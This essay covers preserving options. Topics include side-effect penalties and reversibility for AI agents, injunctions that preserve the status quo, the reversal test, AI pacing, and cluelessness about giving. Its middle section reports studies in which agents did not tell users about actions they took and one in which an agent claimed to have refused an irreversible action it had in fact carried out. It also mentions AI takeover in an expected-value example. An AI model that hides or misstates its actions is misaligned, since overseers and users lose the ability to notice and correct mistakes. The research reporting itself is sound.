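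None of these methods distinguishes good undoing from bad. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, contrast closing the front door with putting the vase back on the belt. Both reverse something the agent did earlier. People want the door closed because opening it was only a means of getting to the shop, but they want the vase to stay off the belt because saving it was the goal. Knowing what would have happened without the agent doesn't settle which actions should be undone, and Lindner and colleagues conclude that the field needs a new baseline. Doing nothing can also be unsafe, as when the agent is driving a car on a motorway.

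Undoing an old change can also be worse than leaving it. Naiff and Goel (2023) note in *Low-impact agency* that other people may have made plans around it, as families farming a long-drained marsh would have. Identity effects are also a problem, because an agent that could predict them and was penalized for all of them would do best to do nothing. Naiff and Goel propose counting only effects that are predictable and that people care about.

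Researchers still use these ideas, but mostly in simple settings. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) again adopts the stepwise baseline. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) describes the existing measures as limited to relatively simple environments, such as grid worlds, because they require fully observable states. In *Learning to Undo* (2025), giving agents an estimate of each step's reversibility and a way to roll back cut catastrophic failures and illegal actions by over 99% in two test environments. But in *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), rollback and other safety methods all failed as the agent's surroundings became harder to escape, while agents reset from outside after each attempt kept learning.

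### What current agents are told

Many agents in use today are language models connected to tools for editing files, sending messages or making bookings, and their developers give them written rules about side effects. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, lists factors to weigh when an action might do harm. These include how severe the harm would be and "how reversible or irreversible it is". They also include the action's counterfactual impact, for instance whether a user could freely find the same information elsewhere, which is a form of inaction baseline. The constitution's first priority is that models should not undermine appropriate human oversight. This deals with the off-switch directly instead of relying on a penalty.

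OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a similar document, tells models to limit the harm from mistakes by controlling side effects, and to ask questions when an action depends on a guess about what the user wants. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". A model following such rules often has to judge for itself what counts as a side effect.

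Some systems put part of that judgment outside the agent. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file needs a person's approval and scrolling down a page doesn't. A separate language model decides about cases in between, such as clicking a button.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions into five classes. The strictest kind of undoing requires that someone recorded the earlier state in full, that the agent can restore it without anyone else's help, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels with the help of an AI system, only 75 of the new ratings matched the original labels, and 67 put the action in a class that is harder to undo. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who could restore the earlier state and whether outsiders might have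 seen the change.

They also tested what happens when someone undoes an agent's edit to a file after a later writer has changed another paragraph. Restoring the original file erased the later writer's work every time. This is the starting-state baseline again, with a colleague's paragraph in place of the sushi. A method that removed only the agent's edit kept the later paragraph, so it produced the file as it would have been without the agent. But if the later writer had changed the same line as the agent, the method left the file alone. Nothing in the file shows what that writer would have put if the agent's words had never been there. (There were only four versions of each test, differing in text encoding and line endings, so this is a demonstration and not an estimate of how often it happens.)

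Recent tests of whether agents take proper care with irreversible actions have had mixed results. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) examined agents whose tools showed them incomplete results. In one version of the test, four of 13 agents went ahead 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the action was reversible. That could be sensible, since a mistake would do less harm. But in another version, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user in at most half of those runs, and people can't undo a mistake they don't know about. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that carried out an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests whether agents notice that merely reading something can change what they can do later.

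Undoing an action can be a mistake. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that had done a job correctly and were then falsely told they had done it wrong. They often damaged their own work trying to fix it. A gate that blocked destructive actions until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time cut this over-correction by about 72% across two models. A rule that treats going back as the safe choice would have made the problem worse, because the earlier state lacked the correct work.

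### Which status quo should a court preserve?

Judges have a similar problem with preliminary injunctions, which are orders that apply until a court can fully decide a case. Lawyers often say such an order should preserve the status quo. Suppose a company leases a marsh and digs drainage ditches in March. The villagers sue in April, and when a judge hears the case in June, the marsh is half dry and still draining.

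The judge could forbid further digging, but the marsh would keep draining through the existing ditches. She could order the company to block the ditches and let the water return to its March level. Or she could try to keep the marsh exactly as it is in June, which would require pumps and suit nobody. If the quarry is also lowering the water, even blocking the ditches may not restore the March level, and it would be odd to hold the company responsible for the difference.

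American courts often define the status quo as the last uncontested state of affairs before the dispute. This resembles a starting-state baseline, except that the judge has to decide when the start was. The villagers will say it was March, before the digging, and the company will say it was April, when the villagers first complained. Courts have also disagreed about how much the status quo should matter, which is the subject of Thomas Lee's *Preliminary Injunctions and the Status Quo* (Washington and Lee Law Review, 2001). *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate* (Bray, 2026) continues the discussion of how the tests should be designed.

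In his 2018 paper on irreparable harm, Sunstein describes his precautionary principle as "paying a premium to freeze the status quo" and keep flexibility while new information arrives. These aims conflict on the half-drained marsh, because leaving the ditches as they are might look like freezing the status quo, but blocking them keeps more options open.

Brooks (2023) argues that preliminary hearings are special because the court will get to reconsider its decision, so judges should weigh the option value of each interim order along with the merits. The judge can then compare the orders with one another instead of first choosing a status quo. If she leaves the ditches open and the villagers win next year, she may have no marsh to give back to them. If she orders the ditches blocked and the company wins, it will have lost a season but can dig them out again.

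A judge has the authority to stop the company for a year, but a council needs a baseline to separate the options it has closed itself from those that other people were entitled to close. If it valued only its own future options, it could find a reason to block almost anything its neighbours wanted to do. The agent that took the sushi in every episode had no baseline, and was only keeping its options open.

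## Do rules for preserving options favour the status quo?

Suppose a town forbids anyone to close off an option for later residents without first showing that the gain is worth it. A builder who wants to put flats on a disused railway yard then has to show that the flats would be worth more than anything else the yard might become, while people who want to leave it empty don't have to show anything. But while the yard stays empty, young families who can't find a home move away, and the primary school loses pupils until it closes, which nobody had to justify because nobody proposed it.

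Critics can object that any rule for preserving options favours the status quo. Such a rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a change. People who apply it count the options that the change would close but overlook those that would disappear without it. They end up protecting present arrangements, and the people who benefit from them, while believing that they are only protecting freedom of choice.

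In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) made a similar complaint about strong forms of precaution, which tell governments to regulate anything that might harm people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He argued that such a principle "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". Long trials protect patients from bad drugs but also keep good drugs from people who need them. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal.

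Another of Sunstein's examples is the American limit on arsenic in drinking water, which was then 50 parts per billion. In the worst case, that limit was causing over 100 deaths a year. A proposed limit of 10 would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. The Environmental Protection Agency also worried that the expense would drive people to private wells, where contamination was high. And if regulation causes deaths by making people poorer, as some researchers think, spending $200 million a year might cause as many as 30. Someone who wanted to avoid every possible risk couldn't choose either limit.

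People nevertheless think that precaution tells them what to do. Sunstein argues this is because they look at only some of the risks, partly out of *loss aversion*, the tendency to mind a loss more than one would enjoy an equal gain. They therefore mind a worsening of the status quo more than a missed improvement. People could easily overlook some lost options in the same way. The builder's flats would visibly take away the yard, while the school's closure would look like something that just happened.

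Sunstein considers the reply that precaution corrects an opposite bias, because officials neglect dangers that won't appear for years. Similarly, an official focused on next year's budget might need a rule that draws attention to the options a project would close off. Sunstein accepts that this works in some settings, but points out that the interests on the other side may be just as neglected. For example, the families who would later move into proposed flats don't attend the planning meeting.

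### How much do people prefer what they already have?

The charge that these rules favour the status quo would matter less if people could weigh present arrangements fairly when reminded to. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students in economics classes a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. In one question, the student inherits money from a great-uncle and chooses among four investments. Some students read that the inheritance was cash, and others that much of it was already in one of the four investments. Any change would incur only insignificant taxes and fees. These are the percentages who chose each investment.

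| Investment | Money already there | Inherited as cash | Money already in another investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate-risk company | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| High-risk company | 28% | 18% | 21% |
| Treasury bills | 29% | 18% | 17% |
| Municipal bonds | 47% | 32% | 21% |

The groups were small, with only 19 students reading the version in which the money was already in municipal bonds. Bonds were also the only investment for which the difference between the first and last columns was statistically clear. But answers to most of the other questions showed the same pattern. In one, students imagined running a firm that could move offices at the new landlord's expense. Students whose firm was in the older of two buildings would pay about 10% more rent for the newer one, while those who started in the newer building wanted 22% off to move to the older one.

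Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions with larger groups. They found the bias in three, including the one about investments, although the differences were statistically unclear for two of the four investments. They found little sign of it in the fourth, about the colour of a new car. One explanation they offer is that a buyer can change the colour just by telling the dealer, whereas someone asked about changing jobs may imagine costs that the question doesn't mention. If so, some apparent bias is ordinary prudence. That explanation fits the investments less well, because the question had ruled out the most obvious costs.

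Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991), in *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo*, studied how households value a reliable electricity supply. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) gives the results for two groups of Californian customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Each group chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with the reliable supply, 60.2% preferred what they had, and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with the unreliable supply, 58.3% preferred what they had, and 5.8% chose the reliable service. Customers used to power cuts may have bought torches and generators, which would make it sensible for them to keep the lower price. That might explain some of the difference between the groups, but probably not why both preferred their existing service by almost the same margin.

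None of this proves that any particular person is making a mistake. In another experiment, students received either a mug or a chocolate bar and could then swap, and about 90% kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord point out that the students may have grown fond of their mugs, which isn't irrational. They use "status quo bias" only for cases where someone wrongly judges an option to be better because it is the status quo. A council that has to judge which policy is better for the district needs a reason other than fondness for the current one.

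### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord wanted a way to detect this error in arguments about ethics. Their main example is a safe, affordable treatment that would raise everyone's intelligence. Some people think its effects would be bad overall, perhaps because cleverer people would invent worse weapons or get bored more easily. Bostrom and Ord ask these people whether *lowering* everyone's intelligence would be good. Nearly all would say no. Those who say no must believe that a small change in either direction from the current level of intelligence would make things worse, and Bostrom and Ord ask them to explain why.

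The general version works for anything that can vary by degrees. Someone who thinks that raising it and lowering it would both be bad has to explain why the present level can't be improved on. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

The argument depends on such levels being rare. A graph could show every possible level of intelligence along the bottom and the value of the results as a hilly line above. A small step in either direction leads downhill only from the top of a hill, called a *local optimum*. Almost every other point is on a slope, where a small step one way leads up. Without some special reason, it would be a coincidence if the present level were at the top of a hill. The argument is weaker for large changes, as Bostrom and Ord note, because a wide stretch is more likely than a narrow one to contain a hilltop.

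Bostrom and Ord allow four ways of meeting the challenge, one of which is to appeal to evolution. If human hearts were the wrong size for human bodies, natural selection would probably have corrected them, so a doctor has good reason to oppose both larger and smaller hearts. Bostrom and Ord think this argument fails for intelligence because conditions have changed. Abstract reasoning is more useful than it was in the Stone Age, food for a larger brain is cheap, and caesarean sections have relaxed the limit that the birth canal placed on the size of a baby's head. Natural selection also favours traits that leave more descendants, and those traits may not make anyone's life better.

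The disruption caused by a change can justify keeping things as they are, even when the present level is not the best. The United States might lose more than it gained by switching to the metric system, though few people doubt that metric is better than American units. Bostrom and Ord would also accept this as a reason not to make everyone four inches taller, since people would have to replace their clothes and alter their buildings for no obvious benefit. They argue that if intelligence were raised, schools would have to rewrite their lessons only once, while the gains would be permanent.

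Another defence of the status quo is that it may be wise to leave things alone when a change could bring only a small gain but might bring a disaster. Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses are larger than the expected gains, and that people find it easier to imagine the losses. They picture a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as clever as modern people. The tribe could not have foreseen benefits such as medicine, let alone music or jokes.

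The remaining reply comes from *person-affecting* ethics, the view that we should benefit people who already exist or will exist regardless of what we do. This view gives no general reason to create cleverer people, and a drastic enough treatment might replace an existing person with someone else. Bostrom and Ord answer that nearly everyone would think it foolish to make themselves duller by eating lead paint, so people should either welcome a small improvement in intelligence or explain why their present level is ideal. They add that children turn into very different people as they grow up, and nobody thinks this drastic change is bad for them.

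### Poison in the water

Transition costs and risks are hard to estimate, so status quo bias could still distort the estimates. Bostrom and Ord's *double reversal test* is meant to prevent this. Suppose a poison that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Scientists have a safe therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to offset the damage. Most people would say everyone should have the therapy.

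Many years later, the poison is about to disappear. If people do nothing, their brains will recover and the therapy will leave them cleverer than anyone was before. It seems absurd for them to put more poison in the water to stay as they are. But if it is good to let intelligence rise in this story, Bostrom and Ord argue, there is a strong case for raising it in a world where nobody ever poisoned the water, because the results would be much the same.

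In the story, keeping the status quo can mean two things. It can mean keeping intelligence at its present level, which requires the therapy when the poison arrives. When the poison leaves, it can also mean letting events take their course, which allows intelligence to rise. (Computer scientists make the same distinction when they choose between a starting-state baseline and an inaction baseline.) Someone attached to the present level should then want to add poison. Someone who doesn't want to add it must think the higher level is acceptable, even after considering all the drawbacks and risks of living with it.

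People can pass this test. If something threatened to make everyone shorter, a government might reasonably give out growth hormone and then stop when the threat ended. Its preference for the present height would be consistent, and the cost of altering every doorway would explain it. Bostrom and Ord also admit that the story shows only that the consequences are similar. Someone who thinks interfering with people's brains is worse than letting them recover can still object to the therapy in the world without poison.

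### Can it be reasonable to prefer the present?

Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that Bostrom and Ord need to modify their description of the reversal test and be clearer about the burden of proof it imposes. Clarke also thinks they miss one way of meeting that burden, and that the test is useful in fewer cases than they suppose. One example Clarke disputes is the tribe of *Australopithecus*. Greater intelligence would probably have lengthened their lives, but Clarke sees no good reason to think it would have made them happier.

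Clarke separates two worries that opponents of enhancement tend to confuse. Making people cleverer might have bad side effects if it worked, or the attempt might backfire. The distinction matters for the reversal test because someone who expects attempts to backfire can oppose a change in either direction without thinking that the present level is best. A patient whose surgeon has shaky hands can refuse to have their nose made longer or shorter without thinking it is already the ideal length. Bostrom and Ord can answer this worry about intelligence because they assume that the treatment is medically safe. Nobody can assume that a political reform is safe, but people who expect one to backfire should still be able to say what they think will go wrong, since otherwise they could use the same worry against every reform.

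Nebel (2015) raises a deeper objection in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, arguing that preferring something because it is the status quo is sometimes fully rational. Nebel relies on the philosopher G. A. Cohen's principle that we have reason to preserve valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something as good or better. In the Bible, God allows Satan to kill Job's children and later gives Job ten more. Job still had reason to want his first children to live, and would have had that reason even if the later ones had been nicer.

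On this view, people who oppose both higher and lower intelligence can argue that either change might destroy valuable ways of life. Nebel considers this only a partial defence, because the benefits of greater intelligence could still outweigh the loss. The view also doesn't protect everything that exists. Suppose a genie offers to make Britain drive on the right, changing every road sign and adjusting every driver's memory for free. Parliament seems to have no reason to prefer the left, since nothing valuable would disappear. The status quo can also be unjust, or keeping it can itself destroy something valuable.

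Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe a small West German town that had to move because there was coal underneath it. Planners offered scores of designs, and the townspeople chose one very like the winding old streets. Samuelson and Zeckhauser present this as a case of status quo bias, but Nebel's argument suggests a kinder reading, on which the street plan was part of a way of life that the townspeople had reason to continue. (A stricter follower of Cohen might object that a copy is not the thing itself.)

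The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* replies that Cohen's principle is just status quo bias turned into a theory. If people would feel protective of existing things whether or not they had any reason to, the feeling is poor evidence for the principle. This weakens the case for the principle but doesn't refute it. Few parents would accept that their attachment to their own children is a bias. Janhonen, in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, goes further than Nebel and suggests that the bias itself probably has some lasting adaptive value. Bostrom and Ord's points about evolution apply here too, since a disposition that helped people survive in small bands could mislead a modern parliament.

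Even if Nebel is right, the argument supports conserving valuable things rather than keeping options open. A council that protects its marsh for ever gives up the option of using the land differently.

### When only one direction can be undone

A defender of option preservation can meet the reversal test without claiming that the present state is best, by arguing that only one of two opposite moves can be undone. This argument resembles Bostrom and Ord's appeals to risk and transition costs, but it would hold even if transition costs were low and the move's average result were good.

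Imagine that archaeologists have found a buried Roman town and are digging two of its hundred plots each year. Digging destroys the layers it exposes, so nobody can dig a plot twice, and later archaeologists will probably have better methods. The director therefore refuses to dig faster. That is a good reason not to speed up, whether or not two plots a year is the ideal rate.

But suppose the director also refuses to slow down to one plot a year. If the team leaves a plot alone this year, it can still dig there next year, so irreversibility doesn't support this refusal and, if anything, is a reason to slow down. The director needs another argument, such as that trained diggers would leave and be hard to replace. The reversal test applies to people who reject a change in both directions, and an asymmetry between the directions explains only one of those rejections.

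The defence is stronger when moves in *both* directions are hard to undo. Suppose a district has 60 hectares of marsh, and its council knows that the right amount is equally likely to be 40 or 80. The district loses 1 unit of value per decade for each hectare above or below the right amount. In ten years a survey will show which amount is right, but the council can afford to rebuild its dykes only once in the next twenty years.

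If the council rebuilds them now, it is equally likely to be exactly right or 40 hectares out for two decades, so the expected error is 40 hectare-decades. If it waits for the survey, it will be 20 hectares out for one decade and then right, so the error is 20 hectare-decades. It should therefore stay at 60 hectares for now, even though that figure is certainly wrong.

The answer would be the same if the district had started with 50 or 70 hectares of marsh, so the critics are right that the argument protects whatever amount between 40 and 80 the district happens to have. But the council isn't biased, since it can say exactly why it is waiting and when it will stop. Its reason would also disappear if no survey were coming, or if the council could afford to rebuild the dykes twice, because waiting would then have no advantage over guessing now.

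All of this assumes that things stay as they are while people wait. Suppose the Roman town is on a cliff and the sea destroys some of its plots every year. If better methods would eventually reveal twice as much about each plot, waiting for them makes sense only if the sea will destroy fewer than half of the plots in the meantime. If it will destroy more, archaeologists who want to preserve what people can learn from the town should dig faster or build a sea wall. A rule for preserving options would then require them to act.

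The railway yard is a milder case. It may look the same for twenty years while the town around it loses its families and its school. The council can apply its rule fairly by asking both the builder and the people who want the yard left empty which options their plan would close over the next twenty years, and how hard it would be to reopen them. Those who want the yard left empty would then have to mention the school. The council might still reject the builder's plan, because an empty yard can become flats later and the town might manage to reopen its school, while nobody is likely to knock down new flats to make a park.

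### Is AI progressing at the right speed?

Suppose someone thinks it would be bad for AI to progress either faster or more slowly than it does now. Faster progress would leave researchers less time to find out whether new models are safe. But there are also reasons to fear slower progress. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists several that people have given, such as that progress may be smoother when it is fast, and that safety work may be most useful just before the dangerous systems arrive. An attempt to slow down could also backfire, in Clarke's sense. *AI pause will likely backfire* suggests that progress might partly catch up after a slowdown, which would delay powerful AI but shorten the most critical period before it.

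These reasons could all be good without showing that the present speed is best. That speed depends largely on competition between companies, the supply of chips and the mood of investors, and it would be a coincidence if these had produced the safest one. Natural selection favours leaving descendants, so it would likewise be a coincidence if it had given people the level of intelligence that makes them happiest.

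*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and counts only the interests of people alive today. The best delay depends on how likely the launch is to end in catastrophe and how quickly safety research reduces that danger. The delay is longest when research progresses at a moderate rate, because very quick research makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow research means people gain little by waiting. Giving less weight to benefits in the distant future usually lengthens the delay, and assuming that life would be much better after the launch usually shortens it. There is normally a best date, but it depends on the assumptions, so someone who defends the present speed has to defend particular assumptions.

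The asymmetry defence doesn't favour the present speed either. Once people know how to build a more capable model, nobody can erase that knowledge, but if they hold off building the model this year, they can still build it next year. That is a reason to go more slowly than now. Opponents of slowing down can answer that delay also causes permanent losses. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that superintelligence might be able to cure, and rejects the idea that going without it is a risk-free baseline. Since there are irreversible losses on both sides, people have to compare how large and how likely they are. The comparison may favour speeding up or slowing down, and there is no particular reason to expect it to favour today's speed.

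It isn't clear what staying at today's speed would involve. *Pause For Thought*, written during a 2023 debate about pausing AI, points out that AI advances partly because hardware improves. If companies stopped training new models for a while but chipmakers carried on, the companies would have more computing power when they started again, and the next models might be a bigger jump. Progress may also speed up if nobody intervenes. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Dean Ball, who signed a 2026 letter in favour of pacing (slowing AI development without halting it), explains that most of the signatories Ball knows want a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's". That would be slower only than the speed they expect if nobody intervenes, so keeping AI at its present speed would mean slowing it more than they propose.

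The double reversal test can help such a person find out what they think. Suppose a chip shortage were about to slow AI progress by a third, and governments could prevent this by paying for new factories. Someone who would let the shortage happen wants slower progress. Now suppose the factories are built and the shortage ends, so that progress will rise above its original speed unless governments close them. Someone who would keep them open is content with faster progress. Only a person who would build the factories and then close them consistently favours the present speed, and they still have to explain why.

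## Does keeping options open help when long-run effects are unknowable?

Suppose a wealthy woman wants to do as much good as she can for everyone who will ever live. She could spend her money this year, on malaria bednets, for instance, or put it in a fund for people to spend a century from now. The fund looks like a clear case of keeping options open. Her successors will know far more than she does, so they should choose better, and all they need from her is the money.

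Tomasik (2013), in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, calls leaving the hard questions to future generations "punting". Tomasik compares people who try to answer those questions now to Socrates trying to work out whether the Higgs boson exists. Socrates had no hope of finding out, but he could have encouraged people to take an interest in such things. Someone in 1800 who tried to guess which specific cause would matter most centuries later would almost certainly have been wrong, but might well have seen the value of peace, philosophical reflection and institutions that help people cooperate. *Doing good while clueless* similarly recommends building "steering capacity", which means making future actors wiser, more capable and better coordinated so that they can handle unforeseen problems.

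*The Case for Strong Longtermism* makes the point in terms of expected value. Suppose nothing the woman could fund today would do more good in the far future, on average, than bednets do now. If something much better will probably turn up later, she should still save her money for it. To resist this argument, a critic has to make the strong claim that it is nearly certain nothing better will ever turn up.

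### Estimates that disagree

Putting money in a fund also changes what other people do before the money is spent, and someone who cares about everyone has to count those changes too. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, part of a series of essays, that once they do, they can't say whether the fund is better or worse than spending the money now. Greaves calls this kind of problem complex cluelessness. DiGiovanni adds that some of the most important possibilities may be ones nobody has thought of, which he calls *unawareness*.

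The argument starts from the idea that probabilities can be too precise. Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, imagines asking a friend for the chance of rain tomorrow and hearing "0.50496847". Nobody has evidence to support that many decimal places. For rain this hardly matters, because any sensible figure leads to the same decision about an umbrella. DiGiovanni thinks it matters a great deal for the far future, where equally sensible figures lead to opposite decisions.

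To compare two plans, DiGiovanni lists the broad ways the future might go, with an extra category for everything nobody has thought of. Each category covers very different worlds. "AI takes control from humans", for example, includes one where AI turns everything into paperclips and one where it leaves humans 1% of the reachable universe. If the first is worth 0 and the second 10, weighting them 80/20 gives an expected value of 2, and weighting them 20/80 gives 8. With no good reason to prefer either weighting, DiGiovanni keeps both, so the expected value becomes a set of numbers. One plan is better than another only if it does better under every reasonable weighting. Otherwise neither plan is better, and they aren't equal either.

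Whether preventing lock-in does good can depend on how we value the futures that would replace it, even though its effects would be huge and lasting and it seems easy to tell which outcomes are worse. DiGiovanni illustrates this, using admittedly invented numbers, with research into AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing damage even if they can't be trusted. Suppose the research lowers the chance that AI permanently takes over by 2 percentage points. Benevolent humans take charge instead in half of those cases, malevolent ones in a twentieth, and something else happens in the rest. A future under AI is worth 0.7, one under malevolent humans −0.2, and the remaining futures 0. If a future under benevolent humans is worth 2, the research raises expected value by 0.0058. If it is worth 0.2, the research lowers expected value by 0.0122.

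Many readers will refuse to believe that a future run by benevolent humans could be worth less than one run by AI that had seized power. If they are right, that particular reversal disappears, but being sure which future is better doesn't settle whether a given project makes it more likely. The research might make AI companies complacent and so raise the chance of a takeover, or it might affect the risk of a war.

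### Money in escrow

People who doubt they can steer such events directly may prefer to build the capacity of those who come later. DiGiovanni divides these efforts by their *footprint*, roughly how much they change the world along the way. High-footprint efforts include building a movement, spreading values, and gaining influence over governments or AI companies. Low-footprint efforts include saving money, making a few connections with like-minded people, and doing research but sharing it selectively.

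High-footprint efforts can go wrong in obvious ways. A movement that warns about a dangerous technology also draws attention to it. Helping the United States win a race to build powerful AI might strengthen liberal democracy, but it might also raise the chance that somebody builds a system nobody can control. These efforts do expand some people's options, but that effect depends on a long chain of other people's reactions.

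Even saving money, which seems much more innocent, can have bad side effects. In DiGiovanni's example, someone puts money in escrow for good opportunities that may come up later, instead of spending it on themselves. Other people might copy them and save money they would otherwise have given to an urgent project. That project might have done enormous good, although nobody could have been confident that it would. Private reflection can have bad side effects too. Someone who spends an evening thinking about how to help the far future, instead of about virtue, may become attached to an idea and later carry out a project that is worse than what they would otherwise have done.

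These worries sound like nitpicking, and DiGiovanni admits as much. Nobody claims that copycat savers are likely to ruin the world. The claim is that the good the fund might do in a hundred years is speculative too, and that people overlook this because it is the effect they intend. If so, there is no such thing as an act that *merely* keeps options open. The woman's fund keeps one option open for her successors while changing an unknown number of other things, and she can't tell whether those changes are good or bad on balance. (The same goes for spending the money, so the argument gives her no reason to do that instead.)

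She also cannot assume that her successors will repair any damage. They will do so only if they want to and the damage is still reversible when they discover it.

The prospect of making better choices later doesn't show that keeping options open is better, either. In an appendix, DiGiovanni compares thinking carefully about how to do good with doing nothing special. Suppose there are two reasonable ways to estimate a project's value. If a person does nothing special, she will later take up a project worth −10 on one estimate and 30 on the other. If she thinks first, she will choose a project worth 5 on both. Thinking first is 15 better on the first estimate but 25 worse on the second. So neither path is better on both estimates, even though only thinking first leads her to a project she can be sure does good.

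### Why a small advantage doesn't break the tie

If the woman can't compare the two plans, a small advantage for the fund may not settle which is better. Suppose that, depending on the estimate, the fund does anywhere from 50 units worse to 80 units better than spending the money now. A bank then offers a bonus that adds 1 unit to the fund's value on every estimate. The range becomes −49 to 81, so some estimates still favour spending and she can't say that the fund is better. The bonus would have to be more than 50 units to settle it.

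If she had judged the two plans exactly equal, a bonus of 1 would have settled her choice. Philosophers use the term *insensitivity to mild sweetening* for cases where a small bonus doesn't settle the choice, and this insensitivity distinguishes plans that can't be compared from plans that tie. The bonus does settle the choice between two otherwise identical funds, because the one with the bonus is better on every estimate.

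In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni (2025) imagines someone who can't tell whether pausing AI development would make a catastrophe more or less likely. This person gives some weight to the nearly 34,000 people who signed an open letter calling for a pause. If the number rose to 40,000, the evidence for a pause would be slightly stronger, but not necessarily strong enough to convince the person that a pause would help on balance.

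The woman still has to do something with her money. DiGiovanni accepts this and thinks she can choose for reasons other than the total consequences, such as honesty, compassion or care for the people she loves. She might even choose the fund because of the bonus. But she can't claim that the fund will probably leave the world as a whole better off.

The view applies very broadly. DiGiovanni answered "I think no" when someone in the discussion thread of *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) asked whether DiGiovanni had ever done anything that was better than the alternative in its expected total consequences.

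### Should one estimate have a veto?

The thread was part of an event on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism. Tremlett and Aldred (2026), in *Announcing*, had invited essays replying to DiGiovanni, with $7,000 in prizes and up to $50,000 more for an exceptional entry. Aldred (2026), in *Results cluelessness critiques competition*, reports that 76 essays arrived and that the judges, who were Clifton, DiGiovanni and the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, kept the $50,000 because none had significantly changed their minds. (One of them was judging attacks on his own argument, so this may not tell us much about the essays.)

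Vinding (2026) gives the most direct defence of keeping options open in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, which accepts that expected values are imprecise but rejects DiGiovanni's rule that a plan must do better on every estimate. Suppose a group of people will be tortured for life unless someone intervenes, and the expected effect of intervening ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it. The rule doesn't favour intervening, because one estimate is worse by a nanosecond. If new evidence replaced that nanosecond of harm with a tiny benefit, the rule would switch to favouring the intervention completely.

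Vinding suggests that one plan can be better than another *to a degree*. When a plan's value compared with doing nothing ranges from a negative number L to a positive number U, one simple measure is

D = (L + U) / (U − L)

The score is 1 when the whole range is above zero, −1 when it is all below, and 0 when it is centred on zero. If we treat spending the money as the woman's default, the fund scores 30/130, or 0.23. With the bank's bonus it scores 32/130, or 0.25, so the small advantage now affects the result.

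For plans in general, Vinding compares the midpoints of their ranges, unless one plan does better on every estimate. One judge objected that this can reverse a verdict for no good reason. The figures below come from Vinding's reply, with the fund and spending as the two plans. The "other event" will happen whatever the woman does.

| Estimate | Fund | Spend | Other event | Fund plus event | Spend plus event |
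|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Second | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Third | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fourth | −1 | −2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Midpoint of range | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Including the other event gives spending the higher midpoint instead of the fund, even though the event doesn't change the gap between the two plans on any estimate. Vinding answers that this may be reasonable when we care about the range of total outcomes, and that it is easier to accept than the torture case. It still seems a serious fault in a rule for choosing between acts. But Vinding offers the rule only as an illustration, and the complaint about the nanosecond doesn't depend on it.

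A graded rule helps the fund only if there is reason to think the top of the fund's range is further from zero than the bottom. Vinding thinks there is, because discoveries that turn a good project into a bad one do the most damage to projects that rely on a single account of cause and effect. Money and capable people can move to another project when that happens, and much of their value lies in being available for uses nobody has thought of yet. DiGiovanni replies in the comments that this doesn't help if the side effects matter more than the intended ones, and sees no reason to think the top is further from zero. I think most readers will agree that Vinding has the stronger argument about vetoes, but the fund still has no numbers to use.

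Another winning essay keeps the imprecise estimates and looks for plans that people can still rule out. Suppose one project is worth 10 on the first estimate and nothing on the second, and another project is the reverse. If the fund is worth 4 on both, tossing a coin between the projects is better whichever estimate is right, since the toss is worth 5 on both. If the fund is worth 6, the coin toss no longer beats it. So this approach would allow the fund only if flexibility were worth enough, and would rule out a fund that was just a mediocre compromise. One judge added that being the best plan on a single estimate is weak support, because the same plan may be terrible on others.

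Other replies question the standard of proof. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* compares the problem to radical scepticism, and points out that people would have almost no beliefs if they had to give up every conclusion they couldn't prove to a doubter. By that reasoning, the woman could keep trusting her judgment that savings are useful. But she has tested that judgment only on ordinary savings, over years, not centuries. *The Trap of Suspended Judgment*, a less developed entry, recommends small, revisable steps. This is close to the advice DiGiovanni attacks, and small steps also have side effects.

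### Setting the unknown effects aside

Clifton has proposed a different way out, called *bracketing*. The woman may have no idea whether bednets are better than the fund overall. But she knows that bednets will save some children's lives in the next few years, which is a reason to buy them. The effects she is clueless about give her no reason either way, so she can set them aside and buy the bednets. She doesn't have to assume that the unknown effects add up to zero.

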